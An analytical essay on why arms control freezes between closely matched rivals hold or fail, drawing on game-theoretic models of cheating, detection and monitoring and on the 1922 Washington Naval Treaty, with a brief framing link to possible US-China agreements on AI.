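# When Arms Control Agreements Between Evenly Matched Rivals Last, and What That Means for Agreements on AI

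## Arms control, parity and how a treaty takes effect

Arms control is an agreement, formal or tacit, between possible enemies to limit the kinds, numbers, testing or use of weapons. Since 1922 the leading military powers have made such agreements about battleships, ballistic missiles, missile defences and nuclear tests. Some broke down within about fifteen years. Rivals kept others for decades, including a few that never became legally binding. This record is newly relevant because people are proposing limits on artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China, two rivals with many reasons to distrust each other.

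Without an agreement, rivals are likely to enter an arms race, each building weapons in response to the other. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, trace this to the security dilemma. A government cannot be sure what a rival intends, so it assumes the worst about the rival's new weapons and builds its own, and the rival reacts in the same way. One way to stop the race is a freeze, in which both sides stay at or near their present level.

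### What arms control is for

The modern idea of arms control dates from roughly 1958 to 1962, when American and British strategists began to look for something more modest than general disarmament, which years of post-war talks had failed to produce. Two of them, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, set out three aims in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961): to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to make preparing for it cheaper. *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (2018), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, states the first aim more narrowly, as avoiding a war that neither side wants. The difference matters because limiting weapons is much less useful against a government that wants war.

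The three aims sometimes conflict. Missile submarines are hard to find and destroy, which makes a surprise attack less tempting, but they are expensive. Most analysts have put preventing war first. In 1976 the strategist Bernard Brodie argued instead that arms control should concentrate on saving money, because he thought a Soviet-American war was very unlikely and its destruction would be impossible to limit.

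Arms control differs from disarmament, which means reducing or abolishing weapons. Arms control may leave the totals unchanged, and Larsen and Wirtz point out that it could even permit more weapons of a certain type if these made a crisis safer. It also doesn't require a treaty. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow made reciprocal cuts, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, without negotiating a formal text.

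Around 1960, a new claim emerged that enemies could have common interests even in military matters, where one would expect the sharpest conflict. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), Schelling wrote of improving a country's own military posture by "collaborating with our enemies". The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), called the existence of such common interests the fundamental postulate of arms control. Both sides can lose a war, in the sense that some other outcome would have been better for each than fighting.

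*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) separates three purposes that governments pursue through arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government seeking advantage tries to limit the weapons in which its rival is strong while leaving its own strengths unrestricted. Maurer argues that successful agreements have tended to serve several of these purposes at once. If so, the parties to a lasting agreement don't need to agree on its purpose, as long as each finds the limits useful. But such an agreement may be in trouble if it fails to deliver what one party hoped for.

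### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategists use "stability" in two main senses. Crisis stability means that neither side has much reason to strike first when war seems close. Arms-race stability means that neither side has much reason to build more weapons.

Jervis explains how a crisis can become unstable even between governments that both prefer peace. If each side's missiles are vulnerable, whoever shoots first destroys much of the other's force. A government that thinks war is probably coming then weighs attacking against being attacked, rather than against peace. Its preparations alarm the other side, which prepares in turn. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The process depends on how much better it is to strike first than second, and on how likely each side thinks war is.

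Some invented numbers show how these interact. Suppose a government rates peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that the rival is about to attack, so if it only wants to minimise expected loss, it strikes once it puts that probability above 60 per cent. Now suppose both sides move their missiles where an attacker can hardly reach them, so that striking first is worth −95. The threshold rises to 95 per cent. This is why early arms controllers cared so much about whether weapons could survive an attack, and why a state can benefit when its enemy's weapons are safe.

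Jervis also thought the standard calculation left out how the government expects to fare if peace holds. If the government in the vulnerable-missile example believes that its position is decaying, and so rates continued peace at −40 instead of 0, it now strikes at anything above one chance in three, even though the weapons are the same as before.

Arms-race stability concerns slower decisions about what to build. Whether one side's buildup leads to ever larger ones depends a good deal on how much it costs to offset the other side's new weapons. If a state can offset 100 new enemy missiles with 50 of its own, and the enemy can offset those with 25, each round of building is smaller than the last and the race dies away. The race grows if every response has to be larger than the step before it. Cheap and effective defences make it more likely that the rounds will shrink.

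Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that the two kinds of stability are one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears a first strike can fire its weapons within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. His best example is Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. That news seems to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba. The deployment was an attempt to repair a weakness over several months, and it helped bring on a crisis that lasted days.

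Acton would apply the term arms-race stability only to weapons building driven by fear of a first strike. The broader meaning is more useful for judging whether a freeze will last, because governments also build for other reasons. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, shows that American governments kept improving their nuclear weapons in the 1970s partly to reassure European allies. That motive remains even when a rival's force is completely safe from attack.

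There are serious doubts about how much either kind of stability explains. Jervis himself found it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off at once if they could have returned to the previous situation. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, goes further and finds little historical evidence for wars of accident or surprise. On this view, governments go to war over political disputes, and the weapons are secondary. Acton replies that nobody claimed otherwise, and that once relations have broken down for whatever reason, it is still better if neither side feels it must shoot first. That seems right, but it is a smaller claim than some advocates of arms control have made. It also means that an agreement did not necessarily prevent a war just because the parties kept it.

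### Rough parity

Rough parity means that neither side expects to gain a decisive lead by continuing to compete. The definition is based on expectations rather than equal numbers because, when two forces differ in kind, it is unclear which numbers should be equal.

Two imaginary states, A and B, each have 1,000 missiles. Each of State A's missiles carries three 200-kiloton warheads (a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT), while each of State B's carries a single 1,000-kiloton warhead.

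| What one counts | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Warheads | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Total explosive force, in kilotons | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two have the same number of missiles, but A has far more warheads and B has more explosive force. Suppose also that an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. A could target all of B's missiles and still have 1,000 warheads left, while B could target only half of A's missiles even if it fired everything. A freeze at 1,000 missiles each would look fair, but it would leave B nervous in a crisis and eager to fit more warheads to the missiles it was allowed to keep.

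Something similar happened in 1972 with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I), which left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers while the United States expected to stay ahead in warheads. By 1985, Cameron recounts, Schelling was complaining that negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons and neglected accuracy, speed and warheads per target. Even if a count reflects the balance fairly well when the parties sign, it can become a poor measure within ten years.

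Governments may also disagree about whether parity exists or whether they need it. In 2013, Acton described a Chinese literature that treated balance and symmetry as part of what strategic stability means. Many of these writers concluded that the classic theory of stability could not apply directly to relations with the United States, because American power was so much greater. A weaker state may suspect that a freeze would make its inferiority permanent, and the stronger state may see no reason to give up its lead. The historical cases can test how far agreement depends on parity.

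### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Most of the formal agreements in the record are treaties, and a treaty does not normally bind anyone on the day leaders sign it. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the general rules. States may agree that signature alone will bind them, but they usually require a further step for major arms treaties.

When a treaty is subject to ratification, a state that signs it confirms the text and expresses willingness to continue the process, but formally consents to be bound only when it later ratifies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* that the time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Two states usually complete ratification by exchanging documents, while each state joining a treaty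 with many members deposits its document with an agreed keeper.

A treaty enters into force when it becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. The negotiators choose the conditions for this. If they set none, the Vienna Convention requires by default that all the negotiating states have consented. When a treaty requires ratification by every state on a long list, any one of them can hold it up. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1996, has such a requirement and is still not in force. Negotiators can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait, though a state can end that arrangement by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

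Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. If a government signed a ban on nuclear tests and then rushed through a series of explosions before ratifying, its actions would be hard to defend under that rule. But this duty is weaker than the obligations of a full party, because it does not cover every departure from the treaty's detailed terms, and it ends once the state has made clear that it will not become a party.

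In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after the Senate gives its advice and consent by a two-thirds vote (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate votes on a resolution giving its consent, and the president then ratifies the treaty, as the guide published by Emory Libraries explains, although people often say that the Senate ratifies treaties.

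The president can also make an international agreement without the two-thirds vote, through an executive agreement. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own authority. Others, which lawyers call congressional-executive agreements, rest on a law that Congress passes by ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress has largely barred the president from making arms control agreements alone. A section of federal law headed *Policy formulation* forbids any action under federal statutes that would oblige the United States to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless it goes through the treaty process or Congress passes further legislation. Because the wording covers obligations, it does not obviously stop a president from holding back a weapon as a matter of policy for as long as a rival does the same.

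### Three ways for an agreement to last

Because the legal steps and the actual conduct of governments can part company, "the treaty lasted" may mean several different things.

An agreement can take effect in the sense of being legally in force. This is the easiest sense to check, since treaties have dates, but it can be the least informative. For example, the Biden administration agreed to extend New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and two years later Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending it, as the Hague security institute HCSS (2024) recounts. The treaty remained in force, but Russia was no longer carrying out all of it.

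An agreement may also be observed, meaning that the parties stay within its limits whether or not the law requires them to. Two governments may, for example, respect a treaty that one of them has signed but never ratified. Confirming observance requires knowing what each side is building or testing, and outsiders can see a battleship far more easily than work inside a laboratory. Parties can also observe an agreement's limits while continuing to compete in other ways. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes how both superpowers accepted the numerical limits of 1972 but spent heavily on better weapons that those limits did not cover.

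Finally, an agreement may shape behaviour after it has lapsed. Governments may keep to the old ceiling, or plan their forces around it, because each expects the other to do so and neither wants to restart the arms race. This is the hardest kind of effect to prove, because a state that stays under an expired limit may be showing restraint or may simply not want more of the weapon. Telling the two apart requires some evidence of what it would otherwise have built, such as a programme it cancelled or a military request its leaders turned down. The same caution applies, less strongly, to treaties in force, because a government can easily keep a promise not to do something it never planned to do.

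No world authority can force a great power to stay in an agreement, and most of these treaties allowed their members to leave. So why have closely matched rivals kept to their limits, in any of these senses, when each could have resumed building weapons?

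## When two rivals both do better by keeping a freeze

A freeze lasts only if both governments prefer it to a race, but that preference isn't enough. Each government may like it even better to keep building in secret while its rival keeps to the limits. If both try this, they end up in the race that neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and rivals who had to choose only once would have no way out of it. Governments face the same choice year after year, so a government that cheats now has to consider how its rival will respond after finding out.

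### When cheating does not pay

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a year is worth F to a government if both sides keep the freeze, R if both race, and T (for temptation) if the government cheats while its rival keeps to the limits. At the end of a year of cheating, the rival detects it with probability p, and if it does, both sides race from then on.

The model also includes a discount factor, δ, which measures how much a government values benefits next year compared with benefits this year. If δ is 0.9, a benefit a year from now is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit today. A government that expects to lose office soon, or thinks the agreement will collapse anyway, has a lower δ.

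Keeping the freeze for good is worth F + δF + δ²F and so on, which adds up to F/(1 − δ). Racing for good is worth R/(1 − δ). A government that cheats for one year collects T straight away, and then faces the race with probability p and the freeze with probability 1 − p. Cheating is therefore worth

T + δ[pR + (1 − p)F]/(1 − δ).

The government keeps the freeze if F/(1 − δ) is at least as large as this. Multiply both sides by 1 − δ, collect the terms, and the condition becomes

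δp(F − R) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − F).

The left side is the yearly loss from falling back into the race, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected and discounted because the loss starts a year later. The right side is the gain from cheating, scaled down because it lasts only one year. The same condition applies to a government that plans to cheat every year until its rival notices. It must hold for each rival separately, using that rival's own values.

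If δ = 0.9, F = 3 and R = 1, the freeze is worth 30 over the whole future and the race is worth 10. With these values, when T = 5 the condition becomes 1.8p ≥ 0.2, so a detection chance of about 0.11 a year is enough. When T = 20, it becomes 1.8p ≥ 1.7, and the chance must be about 0.94. Above T = 21, even certain detection can't sustain the freeze.

| Value of racing (R) | Temptation (T) | Discount factor (δ) | Yearly detection chance needed |
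|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 2.8 | 5 | 0.9 | No chance is high enough |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.9 | No chance is high enough |

F is 3 throughout. The government with R = 2.8 prefers the freeze to the race, but so weakly that the threat of a race doesn't deter it, so a shared preference for the freeze isn't enough. The government with R = 4 is a leader that would rather race. Detection would only lead to the race it prefers, so it won't accept a freeze on these terms at any p.

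Racing for ever is a severe punishment, and it also hurts the side that imposes it. Real governments might well try the freeze again after a few years. If both sides returned to the freeze after five years of racing, the detection chance needed for T = 5 would rise from 0.11 to 0.27, and even perfect monitoring would not be enough for T = 20.

### What parity changes

Parity matters mainly because it lowers R. When neither side expects a decisive lead, racing is expensive and dangerous, with little chance of a prize, so R is well below F for both. When one side is ahead and expects to stay there, its R may be higher than its F.

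A leader might still accept a freeze if its rival made a political concession in return, but that freeze would need better monitoring than one between equals. Suppose the leader values the race at 4 a year and the rival values it at 1, while each values the freeze at 3. Together they get 6 a year from the freeze and only 5 from the race. If the rival makes a concession worth 1.5 a year, the leader gets 4.5 under the freeze and the rival gets 1.5, so each does better than it would by racing, but by only 0.5 a year. If cheating would still gain either of them an extra 2, the detection chance needed is about 0.44, four times what it was when both sides had R = 1.

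*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) reaches a similar result with a model in which rivals always detect cheating, but only after a delay. Between equally powerful states, agreements that divide the benefits evenly are the easiest to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the two sides share a benefit of 1 a year. A side that cheats gets 2 a year until the other responds, after which they race and each loses 1 a year. Future benefits and losses are discounted at 10 per cent a year. Under Fearon's formula, an even split holds if the response comes within about 6.9 years. If one side takes 80 per cent, the other will cheat unless the response comes within about 5.1 years.

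However, if the disadvantaged side loses 2 a year from racing instead of 1, the unequal deal survives a delay of about eight years. A weak state will accept poor terms if racing would hurt it enough. So parity matters most for agreements with equal limits, and most proposals called freezes have roughly equal limits.

There is a good argument that parity can also weaken a freeze. Evenly matched rivals can't hope to win an open race, but a side that builds in secret faces no response until it is discovered. When two forces are nearly equal, even a modest hidden force may produce a lead that open competition never could, which might raise T from 5 to 20.

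Hidden missiles matter more when a freeze is set at a low level. If each side has 1,000 missiles, hiding another 50 adds only 5 per cent to the cheat's force, but if each has ten, it gives the cheat an advantage of six to one. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that holding a state skilled in nuclear technology to a hundred weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because cheating on a ban would shift the balance of power further. Parity therefore supports a freeze better when both forces are large and hard to destroy.

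Parity alone isn't enough. In *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, Bonin (2016) compares pairs of nuclear-armed rivals since 1949 and argues that the effect of the balance of forces depends on how hostile the two sides are and how far they agree on what nuclear weapons are for. When Bonin wrote, India and Pakistan had roughly equal nuclear forces and had agreed on some confidence-building measures, but they had not sought more ambitious limits.

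### Monitoring that reveals too much

If a higher p makes a freeze possible, two governments that want one could open their bases and factories to each other until each was sure the other was keeping it. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why governments so seldom do this.

In the basic model, only one state can arm, and the other monitors it. The two also have a dispute, for example over territory. In each period the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. The arming state decides whether to let monitors in and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to invest in new weapons. The investment may fail, but if it succeeds, the state can demand a better settlement from then on.

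With no agreement, a state that invests in arms also refuses inspections, because inspectors might learn things that would help their government in a war. Coe and Vaynman explain in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the state isn't trying to hide its arming, since both sides already expect it.

An agreement saves both sides the cost of arming and of the response to it. The monitoring state can use part of that saving to offer a better settlement in return for restraint, and can withdraw the offer if it detects cheating. With slightly simplified notation, the arming state keeps such an agreement if

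δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the total saving, λ the chance that an investment succeeds within one period, and τ the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. G is what the arming state would gain from having the new weapons, compared with its position under punishment, and k is the cost of the investment. The logic is the same as in the simple game. The left side is the saving that cheating puts at risk, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

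Some agreements can rely on unilateral monitoring, such as satellites and spies, which needs no help from the other side. These agreements work when the level of monitoring, τ, is high enough to outweigh the temptation to arm. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest such level the transparency requirement. It is higher if a state can arm quickly or if the new weapon would greatly change the military balance.

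When unilateral monitoring falls short, the arming state can raise τ by agreeing to cooperative monitoring, such as inspections or exchanges of data. But an inspector looking for banned missiles may also notice how a base is defended, or that its stores are empty. The more the monitoring state learns, the better its prospects in a conflict, and at some point it would rather use the information than keep the agreement. The security requirement is that openness stays below that point.

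Suppose the monitoring state needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but any arrangement that gives it more than a 40 per cent chance would also reveal where to strike. No level of openness would satisfy both states, so they reach no agreement, even though both would save money with one. The monitoring state could promise not to exploit what it learns, but the arming state has no reason to believe the promise. Fearon recounts that when the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared them to a mouse in a room with cheese: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

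The conflict between the two requirements is worse for some weapons than for others. Producing nuclear material takes a few large plants that work slowly. Turning the material into bombs takes little space and could be done at many military bases, so a ban on that step would need far more intrusive inspections. A country also gives away less by admitting inspectors if civilian firms own the relevant sites and the press reports freely on its affairs than if its army runs everything in secret. Dual-use technology makes the conflict harder to resolve because compliance and cheating can look alike.

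Rivals of equal strength both have something to hide and need reassurance. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and monitor, and their results still hold. If the trade-off is too severe for either side, no agreement is possible. A government willing to accept inspectors therefore still can't get a freeze that depends on inspections if its rival has more to lose from them.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the problem. A trusted third party could inspect and report only whether the state was complying, though each side would have to believe that its rival had no spies on the team. Better sensors could make inspections unnecessary. And states with more open societies are easier to monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War, and find the trade-off in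 all three. They also argue that domestic opposition to arms control is mostly a symptom of the trade-off, because hawks remain unpersuaded without acceptable monitoring. That seems too strong, since a senator may object to a treaty's terms even when nobody doubts that the other side will keep it.

### Why the speed of a response matters

Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring reveals no military secrets, the two states can always find an agreement that holds, however great the temptation to cheat. This appears to contradict the numbers given earlier for the simple game, where with R = 1 and δ = 0.9, no agreement survives once T passes 21, even if cheating is certain to be detected.

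The difference comes from timing. In the simple game, a cheat enjoys T for a whole year before its rival responds. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short and that arming takes many of them, so λ and k are both small. A state that starts to arm has little chance of finishing before its rival notices. The right side of their condition then shrinks towards zero, while the saving on the left does not. If detection is certain and immediate, the cheat gains almost nothing by having signed first, because its rival sees the work begin and responds just as it would have without an agreement.

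Shortening the period has the same effect in the simple game. When T = 50, no yearly check could deter cheating. But if the rival can detect and answer cheating within a month, the cheat collects only a month's worth of the benefit, and a detection chance of about 0.21 a month is enough.

Both results depend on the gain arriving gradually. Neither covers a weapon that a state could finish in one step, or a sudden lead that the rival could never recover from. This danger, called breakout, depends on how quickly the cheat can finish compared with how quickly the other side can notice and respond. Coe and Vaynman reply that a slow response is not an argument against an agreement, because the response would be equally slow without one. But a freeze may itself slow the response, because a country that closes its production lines after signing will start further behind than one that never stopped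 building.

### Rivals that do not want stability

Some critics think all of this misjudges the adversary. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that Russia and China have no interest in stability as the United States understands it. In his view, they think the present order keeps them in second place, are building up their forces to change it, and will therefore refuse any limit that matters. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least. The United States doesn't need a treaty with Britain, and it can't reconcile its goals with those of the rivals it does need one with. Trachtenberg adds that Moscow repeatedly cheated on agreements, and that the largest Soviet buildup of missiles for attacking American forces came after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

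Coe and Vaynman answer that if monitoring is good enough, it doesn't matter whether a rival is revisionist, meaning that it wants to overturn the existing order. The other side would respond quickly to cheating, so it doesn't need to trust the rival. They also point out that even a government that wants superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible.

In the simple game, hostile aims matter only if they change the values of F, R and T. A government can want to overturn the existing order and still doubt that an arms race would achieve that. But if Moscow or Beijing expects to win the race, its R may exceed its F, and then Trachtenberg's conclusion follows however good the monitoring is. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out much of this problem because it assumes that both sides know each other's costs and prospects. Two real governments may each believe that they will win, and although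 at least one must be wrong, neither will want a freeze while it still believes this.

Trachtenberg's evidence is mainly about Russian and Chinese leaders' aims, and it shows less about whether they expect to achieve those aims through a race. His example from 1972 is also weaker than it looks, because the parties could keep the limit on missile defences while competing in offensive missiles. The record of cheating is a bigger problem for the theory, since it suggests that some governments expected the response to be slow or mild.

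### A long future and hard bargaining

A high δ makes a freeze easier to enforce. Fearon's main argument is that it also makes a freeze harder to negotiate. Two governments must first agree on terms, and each prefers different ones. If they expect the agreement to bind them for decades, better terms are worth more, so each government has more reason to hold out for them.

He models the negotiation as a war of attrition over two possible agreements, one better for each side. Both governments hold out until one gives way, and both are worse off while they have no agreement. In his example, each side values its preferred agreement 20 per cent more than the other one, and both discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The expected delay is one year in the slowest outcome the model allows. His formula gives two years at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and ten years at 1 per cent.

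Fearon thinks this describes the early Cold War better than the usual explanation, fear of cheating. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He knew the race was expensive, but he expected the Soviet Union to give in first and thought the eventual terms would be worth waiting for. A government that reasons like this will reject even a freeze it could monitor perfectly.

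The argument has limits, most of which Fearon sets out himself. Real negotiators can usually split the difference instead of choosing between two packages. In models where offers can vary continuously and each side knows what the other wants, the two normally agree at once. When they are unsure about each other, long delays are possible but not inevitable. An obvious stopping place may also shorten the haggling. Few proposals are more obvious than a freeze, but it looks fair only if the two sides are roughly equal and agree on what to count.

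Hard bargaining may even be an encouraging sign, because governments that expected either side to break an agreement would have little reason to spend years arguing over its details.

Both rivals also have to want to start talks. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's great powers aren't alarmed enough by the danger of having no agreement. In the 1960s, that danger became vivid only after the Cuban missile crisis, and nothing comparable has happened since relations worsened again. Officials who do favour talks worry that if they look eager, the other side will demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine.

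Vaynman's recent book, *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when a change of leadership or public unrest makes a government harder to predict. If a state is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, an agreement isn't worth the trouble. If a new leader lowers that to about an even chance, cooperation may be worth the gamble, provided that it comes with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this risking. In a milder response, which she calls hedging, states that used to trust each other's restraint now want a formal agreement with some exchange of information. Neither response requires a state to believe that its rival has become friendly.

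This helps to explain when rivals sign, but political change could also make an agreement end sooner. An agreement that began during one political change may not survive the next, which could bring in a leader who cares less about the future or thinks the race is worth winning. Fearon lists unstable government among the things that make states care less about the future.

### Treaties that ask for little

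States mostly comply with treaties, and a group of scholars in the early 1990s concluded that punishment was largely unnecessary. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suspected that compliance was high because states were choosing treaties that were easy to keep. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts and finds no difference from fifteen concerts in a district that made no cuts, but her orchestras may have switched to simpler pieces.

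"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Greater depth raises the gain from cheating faster than the benefit of complying, so deeper treaties need stronger punishment. In the paper's worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and a discount factor of 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The paper describes the Soviet-American arms limits of the 1970s as shallow and the treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s as deeper, though it notes that the Soviet system that would have built the extra weapons had since disappeared.

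Fearon has a partial answer. If enforcement problems were the only obstacle to deeper agreements, leaders should have resented them and looked hard for better ways to monitor each other. But he finds that in the 1950s important American officials preferred to keep building weapons.

The depth of a freeze is also hard to measure because it depends on the baseline. A freeze requires no cuts from the forces that exist on the day of signing, but it may keep them far below the level they were heading toward. If each side has 1,000 missiles and is adding 200 a year, a five-year freeze leaves it with half as many as it would otherwise have had. Downs and colleagues accept either the status quo or the earlier trend as a rough baseline, and for a freeze the trend is the better choice. Still, their warning means that a limit both sides kept is weak evidence for the theory unless one of them gave up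 something it wanted to build.

They also suggest that demanding agreements may work better with few members, because the parties can leave out states that would often be tempted to cheat. For arms control, this helps only if the states left out can't build the weapon. Any outsider that can build it will make the freeze less valuable to the rivals inside, which lowers F for both.

A freeze between evenly matched rivals should therefore be more likely to last when:

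- each side prefers the freeze, on the terms agreed, to the race it expects;
- secret cheating would take a long time to produce a decisive gain;
- each side can detect cheating and respond before that gain arrives;
- the monitoring this requires doesn't expose secrets that the other side would rather exploit than keep the freeze;
- both governments care about the future and expect the agreement to survive changes of leader;
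- the terms have a stopping place that both sides can accept as fair;
- few outside powers can build the same weapon.

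## The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were each building or planning a new generation of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns at sea. On 6 February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that stopped most of this work. Apart from two ships that the treaty allowed Britain to build, none of the three largest navies began another battleship until 1937.

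### What each navy expected from a race

The American programme began during the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and he kept building after the armistice because he thought a country outside the League of Nations would have to arm itself. Japan's navy wanted eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, the "eight-eight" fleet, to deter an American offensive across the Pacific. The navy's budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of national spending, according to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, by the naval historian John H. Maurer in The National Interest.

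Britain still had the largest fleet, but many of its ships were becoming obsolete and its economy shrank by nearly 10 per cent in 1921. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told colleagues that deciding to race the United States might be a bigger decision than going to war in 1914. The worst outcome for Britain, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), was an expensive race in which it came third. Japanese naval leaders were just as pessimistic, and during the conference they told their chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, "It is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically."

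The United States could expect to win a naval race. Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, told a friendly journalist that if the others refused to settle, his country would join the race in earnest. But the money had to come from Congress, which had voted overwhelmingly for a resolution by Senator William Borah calling for a conference to cut naval spending. Neither Harding nor the British and Japanese governments could be sure whether Congress would fund a race.

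### The terms

Harding opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with a short welcoming speech. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, then surprised the delegates by naming the ships that each country should scrap or stop building. Hughes had overruled American admirals. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* recounts that the General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, protested in vain against the cuts.

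The treaty's text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), has these ceilings:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of American total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
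| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

For the three main navies this is a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Other warships, apart from carriers, were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a country could build as many of them as it liked. The signatories also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, except for the two British ships and a few that France and Italy could begin from 1927.

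The ratio of Japanese to American tonnage caused the hardest bargaining. The Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, near its own bases. American planners had also concluded that Japan could win with about 70 per cent, so they insisted on 60. No figure could satisfy both navies, because each wanted to be able to win that war. The two demands differed by 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest permitted size.

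The two governments solved this by limiting bases as well as ships. Katō accepted 60 per cent, and in return the three powers agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and outlying Japanese islands such as Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii. Without strong forward bases, the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan early in a war. Hughes gave up little, since he believed Congress would refuse to pay for such bases in peacetime.

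The treaty produced rough parity between fleets of unequal size. The historian Sadao Asada, quoted by the defence analyst Matthew Costlow (2022), judged that neither the Japanese nor the American navy could now mount an offensive against the other. But in the same period, Japan's defence policy began to treat war with the United States as inevitable rather than hypothetical.

### The Senate's vote and the baseline

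The Senate approved the naval treaty on 29 March 1922 by 74 votes to 1, with only Joseph France of Maryland opposed, according to the Congressional Record (1922). Senators objected far more to a companion treaty, which they had approved days earlier by only 67 to 27, four votes more than it needed, according to Westcott's *Notes on International Affairs from March 5 to April 5*. That treaty committed the United States to consult Britain, Japan and France about disputes in the Pacific, and some senators feared an alliance.

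The naval treaty could take effect only when all five governments had deposited their ratifications, which they did on 17 August 1923, eighteen months after signing. The negotiators had counted the building holiday from the first day of the conference, so the delay didn't push back its end.

During the Senate debate, a senator from Mississippi read out a magazine article that corrected a popular misunderstanding. By the magazine's estimate, the navy that the treaty permitted would cost the United States about $50 million a year more than its existing navy, but $120 million less than the one it would soon have had without the treaty. Whether the treaty saved money therefore depended on the baseline, a problem that Downs and colleagues later raised about treaties in general.

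### Why battleships needed no inspectors

A battleship took years to build, usually in open yards that foreign agents and reporters could watch. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear if anyone started one, and the French and American governments took a similar view. Coe and Vaynman cite this to explain why the powers could agree to limit capital ships without inspections. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty considered such small excesses unimportant.

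Coe and Vaynman describe the naval treaties as having no cooperative monitoring, which is nearly right. The signatories had to tell one another when they laid the keel of a replacement ship and what its tonnage and main dimensions were, but they had no right to enter one another's shipyards to check.

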